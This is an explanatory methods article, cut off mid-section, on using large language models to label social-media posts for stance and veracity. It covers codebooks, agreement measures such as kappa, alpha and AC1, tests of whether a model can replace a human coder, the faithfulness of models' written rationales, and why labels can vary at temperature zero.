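# Large language models as annotators of social-media posts: agreement with human coders and the faithfulness of their written explanations

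## The labelling task and its terms

Text annotation, which social scientists also call coding, means assigning labels to texts according to written rules. A researcher who wants to know whether opposition to a vaccine mandate grew over a year, or how many posts about an earthquake were false, must first have every post in the sample labelled. People used to label all the posts, or at least enough of them to train a specialised classifier. Many researchers now use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. LLMs are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers often ask the model to give a written reason for each label.

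Researchers usually use the labels in some further analysis. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) asked whether people post fewer misleading tweets after other users have corrected them. This required a misleadingness score between 0 and 1 for each tweet, which a GPT model supplied. Hand coding on that scale is expensive and slow, and coders are often inconsistent with one another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) contrasts these drawbacks with the promise of LLMs, which is correct labels at little cost from a few well-written prompts. For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected papers that used LLMs as measuring instruments, all from eight flagship social science journals. The models' output was often central to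 the analysis, but the checks on it were inconsistent and limited.

### Coders and codebooks

A human coder assigns labels to texts by following a codebook, a set of written rules for deciding which label a text gets. Coders may be experts, trained students, or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform.

Researchers use codebooks because everyday words are too imprecise for measurement. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events in the news, does not count them as protests. A coder relying on the ordinary meaning of the word would therefore mislabel such rallies in one of the two datasets. To avoid this, Halterman and Keith divide each codebook entry into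 a label, a short definition, clarifications of what the label includes and excludes, and optional examples. Their entry for "riot", from a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, defines it as a violent clash between sizeable groups, generally excluding clashes that involve state forces, so students fighting the police would be labelled a "violent political demonstration" instead.

The distinctions between labels can be fine. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses an event scheme that labels announcing a hunger strike as threatening, carrying it out as protesting, and ending it after negotiations as yielding.

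An LLM annotator is a large language model that a researcher instructs to label posts using the same labels and rules as human coders. The researcher puts the codebook and the post into the prompt and asks for one of the permitted labels, and a script extracts the label from the reply. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word, and researchers commonly set it to zero.

Studies cannot always give models the same rules that the human annotators had. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, gave their human annotators and their models identical instructions and definitions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) could not do this, because most of the studies it replicated had never published a codebook. The researchers reconstructed one for each study by having GPT-5.5 draft it from the published article and then correcting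 the draft. Even with a codebook in the prompt, a model may not apply it. High accuracy does not show that it did, according to He and colleagues, because a model may reach the expected label through the familiar meaning of the label's name.

### Stance and sentiment

Stance is whether a text favours a named target, opposes it, or does neither. The target may be a person, policy, movement or statement. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition, and distinguishes it from sentiment, the positive or negative emotion in the wording.

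Here is an invented post, from a town that has just abolished a fee for driving into its centre:

> Best news all week: the council has scrapped the congestion charge! Two years of it and not one car fewer in the centre.

The post's tone is delighted, and its stance towards the congestion charge is "against". If the researcher instead names "the council's decision" as the target, the stance of the same post becomes "for".

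A post can also be negative in tone but supportive in stance, as in "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025). Burnham's example, "I'm voting for Joe Biden", carries no detectable emotion and could come from an enthusiast or from someone who thinks Biden is the least bad option. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had crowd workers label more than 4,000 tweets for both sentiment and stance, and found that even perfect knowledge of the sentiment was not enough to determine the stance.

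Their instructions also allow coders to infer a stance that the tweet does not state. A tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field counts as against Donald Trump, although it never mentions Trump. Coders could also choose "the author is neutral" or "there is no clue", but they chose neutral for less than 1% of the tweets, so Mohammad and colleagues merged the two options into "neither". In that dataset, "neither" therefore nearly always means that the tweet does not reveal a position, rather than that its author is neutral.

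Other codebooks are stricter. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), which studies comments on user-written corrections on the Chinese platform Weibo, bars coders from inferring stance from emotion, insults, punctuation or a shared topic. A rhetorical negative question counts as opposition. Coders label a comment "neutral or other" if two readings remain equally plausible.

Even with good rules, coders need to know what a post is about. Burnham discusses two tweets from a widely used dataset that, on Burnham's reading, both side with the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision after its quarrel with Trump. The coders marked one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because the second group had not heard of the quarrel. Researchers score an LLM annotator by comparing its output with a reference label, which usually comes from human coders and may be wrong.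 An LLM annotator that marked both Univision tweets as against Trump would be scored as wrong on the second, even if Burnham's reading is correct.

### Replies to rumours

Researchers who study breaking news use a different set of stance labels. They define a rumour as a circulating story that people find credible but cannot yet verify, and which may turn out to be true. For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) collected Twitter threads that began with such a story and had coders label each reply's stance towards it. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) then used the scheme for RumourEval, a public competition between automatic systems, calling its labels support, deny, query and comment. The examples below come from a RumourEval thread about the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney.

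| Label | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Backs the truth of the rumour | The opening tweet, which reports ISIS flags on display |
| Deny | Rejects the truth of the rumour | "not ISIS flags" |
| Query | Asks for evidence | "how do you know it's an ISIS flag?" |
| Comment | Adds something that does not help to settle the truth of the rumour | "More on situation at Martin Place in Sydney" |

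A post supports a report if it passes it on as fact, whether or not the writer approves of what happened. Someone horrified by the report of flags still supports it by repeating it as fact. Coders need the whole thread, because replies answer one another. One person in the Sydney thread wrote "no she can't cos it's actually not", which reads as a denial only if you have seen the question before it. The comment label is the least clear of the four. Derczynski and colleagues concede that many comments imply support, since people who doubt a story tend to dispute it.

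### Veracity

Veracity is whether the factual claim in a post is true, false or unverified. For RumourEval, journalists in the research team determined it by finding official statements or other trustworthy evidence. For example, they labelled a tweet reporting that the singer Prince would perform in Toronto that day as false. Of the 330 threads in the dataset of Zubiaga and colleagues, 159 carried rumours that proved true, 68 carried rumours that proved false, and 103 carried rumours that stayed unverified.

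A careful reader can tell the stance of the congestion-charge post from its text. To judge its veracity, the reader also needs the town's traffic counts, which show whether traffic fell. Coders sometimes need outside knowledge to judge stance too, as the Univision tweets show, but they use it to understand what the author meant. Veracity depends on the facts, whatever the author meant, and the right label also depends on when the coder checks. In the Zubiaga data, the median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one more than fourteen, so a correct label could be out of date within hours.

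Several labels are easily confused with veracity. One is endorsement, or whether a post's author accepts the claim. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, took three claims that the American fact-checking outlet PolitiFact had already rated false or mostly false, among them that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. They sorted Reddit comments into those that propagate the claim, those that correct it, and the rest. The claim is equally false in all three groups, but a comment that repeats it to debunk it does not endorse it. *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* (2022) likewise distinguishes stance detection, which records the author's point of view, from deciding whether the claim is true, though the recorded stance may help someone else verify the claim.

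The terms sometimes overlap. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes fact-checking tasks in which the veracity label is the "stance" of evidence, such as a Wikipedia sentence, towards a claim it supports or refutes. In these tasks, "stance" means the relation between evidence and claim rather than an author's opinion.

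Whether a claim is worth checking is decided before whether it is true. Ocampo and colleagues call a claim check-worthy if it can be verified and the public has reason to care about it. They use separate labels for factual claims too unimportant to check and for statements that make no factual claim. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021) gives the example "The sky is blue", a factual claim that is not worth checking. "Not one car fewer in the centre" is probably worth checking, at least for a local newspaper.

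In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) asked coders seven questions about each tweet. For the question on apparent falsity, coders rated how far the tweet appeared to contain false information on a five-point scale. They were told that this was not a judgement of its actual factuality, and they could rely on signs such as a link to a reputable source. A model that matches these labels reproduces the coders' impressions, which is a weaker achievement than telling true claims from false ones.

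### Rationales, plausible and faithful

A rationale is the free-text reason a model writes for its label, the sense used in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020). Some researchers dislike the word because it suggests human-like intent; here it refers only to the text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) distinguishes free-text explanations from highlights, which mark the words in the input that account for the label. Free text is more expressive because it can include information that is not in the input. Human coders sometimes write reasons too. In *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation* (2021), they were instructed to note briefly why they chose each label and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

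Models sometimes produce rationales without being asked. Halterman and Keith prompted a small model, Mistral-7B, to return a label "with no other text". For a news story about a schoolboys' demonstration that ended in scuffles and firing at a barricade, it returned "violent political demonstration" and then a paragraph of explanation. The explanation followed the codebook's definition closely, but added that both the crowd and the security forces had started the violence, although the news story does not identify who started it.

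In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that asking how good such an explanation is conflates two properties, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. It can have either property without the other. They give the example of a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. Training makes its explanations resemble those people write, but nothing ties them to how the other model made its decisions.

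Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness by reading explanations. Judges who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Reference labels do not help either, because an explanation can correctly report why the model chose a wrong label. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) keep the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness in *From Plausible to Actionable*, where they describe the explanations that LLMs give for their own output as highly plausible and questionably faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly,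 so researchers rely on indirect tests, which can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a researcher gives an LLM annotator the congestion-charge post and a line from the author's profile that names a political party. The model returns the label "against" and this rationale: "The author celebrates the end of the charge and says it did nothing to reduce traffic."

- Does the label match the one a human coder would give?
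- Does the reason convince a reader?
- Does the reason report what drove the label?

The answer to the first two is clearly yes, but the third is open. If the model would have labelled the same words "neither" under a different party's name, then the party influenced the label and the rationale omits this. Conversely, a rationale can be faithful even when the label is wrong and few readers would accept the reason. For example, a model might label the post "for" because it opens with "Best news", and give exactly that as its reason.

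## Collecting human labels and measuring agreement with them

Whether the model's label matches a human label is the easiest of the three questions about the congestion-charge post to quantify. The agreement score depends on who the human coders are, which posts they label and how the researcher handles their disagreements. The same model can therefore score very differently against two sets of human labels.

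### Choosing the coders and the posts

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using experts where possible and highly trained crowd workers otherwise. Experts are expensive, and many projects can afford only one. Students cost less, and they often train by coding a few posts together and discussing the hard ones. This increases their agreement, but the discussion can also settle questions that the codebook leaves open, and those decisions aren't passed on to the model. Crowd workers are cheap and quick, but they have less training and less reason to read carefully. For veracity, researchers can also use fact-checkers' published verdicts.

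The researcher must also decide which posts people label. A random sample represents the whole collection, so a score on it should roughly hold for the rest, but it works poorly for studying anything rare. If one post in a hundred is false, 400 random posts will contain about four false ones, too few to show whether the model can find them. Researchers therefore often add posts that probably belong to the rare class.

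Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, collected human labels for cancer misinformation on Reddit. They had one model flag suspicious posts, then ran three more models on the flagged posts and an equal number of unflagged ones. They drew 400 posts on which the models agreed, 200 classified as misinformation and 200 as not. Two specialists in cancer care labelled all 400, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. The final labels identified 161 posts (40%) as misinformation. The researchers' final classifiers jointly flagged only 1.3% of the remaining 134,000 or so posts.

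Enrichment saved the specialists from reading hundreds of harmless posts, but this version also left out every post on which the models disagreed. Such posts tend to be hard for people too, as an experiment described below shows. The classifiers that Pessianzadeh and colleagues selected caught 98% of the misinformation in the sample, but they would probably catch less of it among random posts. Consensus among the models also did not guarantee a correct label. The experts identified 161 misinformation posts in the whole sample, so at least 39 of the 200 posts that the models had flagged were not misinformation by the experts' judgment.

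Another choice is whether people label posts from scratch or check labels suggested by a model. Checking is faster, but an unsure coder may accept the suggestion, which pulls the human labels towards the model's. Agreement between the two would then partly measure the model's agreement with itself. Independent coding avoids this if coders see neither the model's labels nor one another's.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

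Percent agreement is the share of posts that receive the same label from both annotators. It is easy to understand, but two annotators who label at random will also agree on some posts, especially if both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a human coder and a model both label the same 200 posts by their stance towards the congestion charge. Each row of this invented table covers the posts that the human gave a particular label and shows how the model labelled them.

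| Human label | Model: against | Model: neutral | Model: for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| Neutral | 12 | 60 | 8 | 80 |
| For | 3 | 15 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 65 | 83 | 52 | 200 |

The human and the model agree on 50 + 60 + 42 = 152 of the 200 posts, so observed agreement is 0.76. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same label totals but assigned the labels at random. The human labels 30% of the posts "against" and the model 32.5%, so both would assign "against" to about 0.30 × 0.325 = 0.098 of the posts by chance. The same calculation gives 0.166 for "neutral" and 0.078 for "for". Chance agreement is the sum of the three, 0.34, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.64.

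Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher calculates the expected disagreement by pooling the labels from all annotators and finding how often two labels drawn at random would differ. Here the annotators disagree on 24% of the posts, and two labels from the pool of 400 would differ 66% of the time, so alpha is also 0.64. With two annotators and no gaps in the data, the two measures are usually close. Alpha also works with more than two annotators, with posts that some of them skipped, and with ordered labels, where confusing "for" with "against" can count as worse than confusing "for" with "neutral". In their basic forms, both measures treat every disagreement as equally bad, so the five posts in the table on which the model reversed the human's stance count no more than five confusions with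 "neutral".

A single figure also doesn't show which labels account for most of the disagreement. Per-class recall is the share of posts with a given human label to which the model gives the same label. It is 0.83 for "against" (50 of 60), 0.75 for "neutral" and 0.70 for "for". Precision is the share of posts with a given model label to which the human gave the same label. For "against" it is 0.77 (50 of 65). The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number per class, and is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over the classes, here 0.76. Some papers instead report a weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size, so a rare class has little effect on the score.

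The column totals also differ. The human found 60 supporters of the charge and 60 opponents, while the model found 52 supporters and 65 opponents. A researcher who used the model's labels would report that the town leans against the charge, and a kappa of 0.64 does not show this difference.

### When the important label is rare

Veracity labels are often imbalanced because most posts in a collection are not false. Suppose the human marks 10 of 200 posts as false, and the model labels the same posts as follows.

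| Human label | Model: false | Model: not false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not false | 9 | 181 | 190 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The model's labels match the human labels on 186 of the 200 posts, an agreement of 0.93. A program that labeled every post "not false" would reach 0.95, because only ten posts are false. Chance agreement is 0.887, so kappa is only 0.38. Recall for the false posts is 0.50, because the model found five of the ten, and precision is 0.36, because nine of the 14 posts it labeled false were not. With so few false posts, the recall estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.76.

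An enriched sample would narrow that interval, but it would also change kappa and precision. If half of the 200 posts were false and the model's error rates stayed the same, kappa would rise from 0.38 to 0.45 and precision from 0.36 to 0.91. Kappa and precision from an enriched sample therefore do not apply to the full collection unless the researcher weights the posts to undo the enrichment.

Some researchers distrust kappa when labels are lopsided and add a measure called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less in such cases. For the two cancer specialists, Pessianzadeh and colleagues report both:

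| What the specialists judged | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the post contains misinformation | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The author's stance towards the misinformation | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Type of misinformation | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| How risky the misinformation is | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Much of the apparent disagreement about the type of misinformation seems to arise because some labels are much more common than others. But the specialists really did judge risk differently, so expertise alone does not produce agreement on a vague category. AC1 can also be misleadingly high. It would be 0.92 for the invented veracity table, although the model missed half of the false posts. When a study is mainly about a rare label, recall and precision for that label are more informative than any overall measure.

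### Raw and adjudicated labels

When coders disagree, the researcher can keep all their labels or reduce them to one per post, either by majority vote or by adjudication, in which another person decides. Most studies then score the model against the single label.

*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label 403 newspaper headlines about that year's measles outbreak in Bangladesh. One set of labels, which Ahmed calls "stance", records whether a headline amplifies the risk, assigns blame, reassures, or simply informs, rather than its position on a target. Two people independently coded 153 headlines, a sample that overrepresented blame, without seeing the model's labels. Their kappa on the four categories was 0.48. A third analyst then resolved their disagreements, and the model matched the resulting labels on 93% of the headlines, with a kappa of 0.89.

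The 0.48 measures agreement between two coders, while the 0.89 measures agreement between the model and a cleaned-up set of labels, so the figures don't show that the model is nearly twice as reliable as a person. The model could not have agreed that well with both original coders. If it had matched each of them on 93% of the headlines, they would have matched each other on at least 86%, which is almost impossible given a kappa of 0.48 on this sample. Disagreement between two coders always limits how closely any annotator, human or machine, can agree with both of them.

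The 0.89 does show that the model and the third analyst applied the written rules in much the same way. The codebook had firm rules for borderline cases, which the third analyst followed strictly and the model had in its prompt. For instance, a death count always amplifies risk, and mentioning a shortage is not blame unless the headline says that someone or something was at fault. Coders might disagree about whether an invented headline such as "Districts run short of measles vaccine" blames the government, but anyone who follows the rule strictly will not label it as blame.

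Ahmed does not report the model's agreement with each original coder, which would be the figure to compare with 0.48. Ahmed also does not state whether the third analyst could see the model's labels while deciding. If the analyst could see them, the adjudicated labels were not fully independent of the model.

In the same study, the coders first labelled sentiment as negative, neutral or positive, and their kappa was a poor 0.37. Ahmed merged neutral and positive, which raised kappa to 0.78, and the model scored 0.75 against the adjudicated labels. The model looks about as good as a person on sentiment, but far better than a person on framing. The most likely explanation is that the coders had already agreed on most of the sentiment labels, so adjudication had fewer disagreements to resolve.

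### Models and people on 14 political-science tasks

A fairer comparison measures the model's agreement with individual people against those people's agreement with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* does this on a large scale. Its 14 yes-or-no questions, each taken from a different published political-science study, include whether a campaign message attacks an opponent and whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security threat. The three researchers, all doctoral students, drew 100 texts at random for each question and labelled every text separately, without discussing hard cases. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks.

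The human coders agreed well on some questions and hardly at all on others. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, no better than chance, for whether a parliamentary speech is emotive. The researchers therefore split the tasks into seven with a human alpha above 0.4 and seven with a lower alpha.

| | Higher-reliability tasks | Lower-reliability tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha between the human coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
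| Alpha between a model and the human coders (12 of the 13 models) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Share of a coder's labels that models match when the other two coders agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| The same share when the other two coders disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Except for Mistral-7B, the oldest and weakest model, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Their agreement was lower on the tasks where people also agreed less. In the lower group, all twelve slightly exceeded the human figure, which can happen when people make scattered mistakes that a more consistent annotator doesn't make.

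The bottom half of the table shows that the disagreements fell on the same texts. Three coders answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority label, even when they disagree. The figures of 0.66 and 0.65 mean that, on texts that split the coders, the models matched the majority label only about two-thirds of the time. The models also disagreed with each other more often on these texts, where two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 24% of the time, compared with about 8% where the coders were unanimous.

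Subject specialists also disagreed more on the texts where the models disagreed. The researchers recruited five political scientists for two of the tasks and gave them 20 texts per task. The models had agreed on half of these texts and disagreed on the rest. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models had agreed and 60% on the others, which is not much better than chance.

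The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, each of whom labelled 20 texts chosen in the same way. The crowd workers, too, disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. The models agreed with the three coders more than the crowd workers did, with an average alpha of 0.33 against 0.20, and were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 tasks. Both averages are low partly because the researchers chose half of the texts for their difficulty.

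If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. The researchers tested this on one task with poor agreement, judging whether advice to American presidents during Cold War crises discussed the adversary's domestic politics. They wrote sharper definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and then the coders and models labelled the texts again. Alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

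The coders may have improved partly because they had written the new rules themselves and were seeing the texts for a second time. That cannot explain why the models also improved. It also cannot explain the improvement among the crowd workers, because separate groups used the old and new codebooks, and the group with the new one disagreed less among themselves.

In the same data, scoring the models against the majority vote of the three coders, instead of against each coder in turn, raised alpha by 0.08 on average. This increase is far smaller than the gap in the measles study, where one person applied strict rules to every disputed case. The researchers add that higher agreement does not necessarily mean more accurate labels, since a majority can outvote a coder whose reading is defensible.

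They conclude that, on quality alone, there is little reason to prefer careful human coding to a capable model, and that a mismatch with a human label should not automatically count as the model's mistake. The evidence for this is good but has limits:

- With 100 texts per task, a few labels can shift alpha a great deal when "yes" is rare. In four tasks the coders gave the same label more than 85% of the time, yet their alpha was below 0.45.
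- The coders had no training or practice round, and the researchers accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The models might then have fallen short of the human figure.
- GPT-5.5, which drafted the codebooks, was also one of the models tested, so their wording may have suited it. The main pattern did hold for the better models in three further tasks with codebooks that other researchers had written.
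- The texts include parliamentary speeches, party manifestos, World Bank loan conditions and medieval advice to rulers. None of the 14 collections consists of ordinary users' social-media posts, and none of the questions asks whether a claim is true.

A model and human coders can also have similar agreement rates but make different errors. On texts that divide people, a model might always lean towards "yes" while human coders lean both ways. Its alpha could then look normal even though it labelled too many texts "yes". For this reason, the researchers propose reporting a range of results that allows for the ambiguous texts.

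### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

No single kappa or F1 threshold shows that a model is good enough for every task, because the best achievable score varies. A simple alternative is to hold out one human coder and compare the model with that person. The model is performing like another human coder if it agrees with the remaining coders as well as the held-out coder does.

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test turns this idea into a formal decision. It needs at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 posts. Suppose coders A and B label a post "against", coder C labels it "neutral", and the model says "against". With C held out, the model matches both remaining coders and C matches neither, so the model does better on this post. With A held out, the model and A each match B but not C, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

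The researcher repeats this for every post, then calculates two shares for each held-out coder. One is the share of posts on which the model did at least as well as the coder, and the other is the share on which the coder did at least as well as the model. The model wins against that coder if its share is significantly higher than the coder's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the money and time that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders after a correction for running several tests at once.

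The allowance can decide whether the model wins. Suppose that over 100 posts the model does at least as well as coder C on 85, and C does at least as well as the model on 90. If C is a crowd worker, the model has to beat 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Its 0.85 is higher, but with so few posts the lead could easily be luck (p = 0.16), so the model does not win. If C is an expert, the model has to beat only 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and it wins with the same labels (p = 0.002). In the experiments that Calderon and colleagues ran, nearly every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. A pass therefore means little unless the researcher states and justifies the allowance.

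Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test on nine of them with some form of prompt. They acknowledge that the test has weaknesses. A model can pass because the human coders were poor, so researchers should always report how well the coders agreed. A model can also pass by always giving the most common label. In one task, rating whether summaries were consistent with their source, the majority of coders gave the top score to 89% of the items, so a model that gave everything the top score would pass. The same would probably happen in the invented veracity example if three people labelled the posts and the model always answered "not false". As a remedy, Calderon and colleagues give more weight to items with rare labels.

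They also offer a version for projects with a single trusted expert, which tests whether the model or a non-expert comes closer to the expert's labels. This helps a researcher choose between the model and coders who cost less than the expert, but it cannot show that the model could replace the expert.

The original test requires the same coders to label all the posts, which rules out many crowd-sourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha falls by no more than a small margin, by default a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by no more than about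 0.04.

They applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. Using the best prompt for each model raised the figure to 95, but also gave the models several chances to pass. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four of the datasets. One image dataset came with independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts against them. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

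Passing either test is evidence that the model can stand in for a typical member of this group of coders on this task. It does not show that the labels are true, because neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the coders. If the coders and the model all label a false rumour as true, the tests count that as agreement. A pass also means little when the coders barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where alpha is at least 0.2. The question about emotive speeches had an alpha of −0.02, so it would not qualify.

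A typical coder's labels may also be a poor predictor of the labels given by coders from a smaller group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with the whole pool of coders. When Omar and colleagues tested the models separately within 13 demographic groups, only one passed in every group, and the other three failed among the Latinx coders.

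## Running the model at temperature zero

Once the human labels are ready, the researcher runs the model on the same posts, usually with the temperature set to zero so that each post should get the same label every time. This setting removes the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words, but it does not guarantee identical labels or make the labels more accurate.

### From scores to a label

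An LLM writes its reply one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Before each token, the model converts all the text so far, including the codebook and the post, into a long list of numbers that represent patterns in the text, then uses them to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* compares this to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. An LLM has thousands of predictors, which it calculates itself, and every token in its vocabulary is a possible outcome.

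A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a post about the congestion charge reads "Paid the charge again this morning. Roads were lovely and quiet, though." The table gives invented scores for the three permitted labels and the probabilities that result when all other tokens are ignored.

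| Label | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Neutral | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Against | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Dividing the scores by a small T widens the gaps between them. The gap of 0.2 between "for" and "neutral" becomes 0.4 at T = 0.5 and 4 at T = 0.05. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top label approaches 1. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

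At temperature zero, the model labels this post "for" every time. It would also do so if the score for "for" were 8.0, which would give that label a probability of 0.997 at T = 1. The researcher sees the same label in both cases and can't tell that "neutral" scored almost as high in the first. Some services can show this by returning the probability of each token the model chose, as Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes. The researcher can also run the post many times at T = 1 and count the labels.

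### Why labels can still change at zero

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the scores slightly.

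Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order to the way servers process requests in batches, because the size of a batch affects how the server splits up the sums. A post might share a batch with three other requests in one run and thirty in the next, depending on how busy the server is. The lab rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. It points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result.

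To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slowed a separate speed test from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar option in SGLang, a program for running open models. Researchers can use such fixes only if they control the software that runs the model.

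A label is usually only a token or two, so it has fewer chances to diverge than a reply of 1,000 tokens. The measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) are more informative for such short outputs. The team ran prompts 50 times each on several small open models and recorded how much the token probabilities moved. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably. The pattern was similar across models and processors, and larger batches increased the variation. A label is therefore at risk of changing between runs mainly when two labels are nearly tied. For example, if "for" has a probability of 0.45 and "neutral" 0.44, a tiny shift can reverse their order.

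*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared whole replies at temperature zero. Repeating the same prompt produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count any difference in wording, so the share of changed labels would probably be much lower.

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that a commercial model's behaviour can change even when its version name does not. Choosing a dated version reduces this risk, but only until the provider withdraws it. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the 13 November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months later, and a replication may easily take longer than that to begin.

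Reasoning models add another source of variation. They write a reasoning trace, often a long one, before the reply. If the software samples the trace at a temperature above zero, two runs can reason differently and produce different labels.

### Which models still accept the setting

By late 2026, several major providers had restricted or removed the temperature setting:

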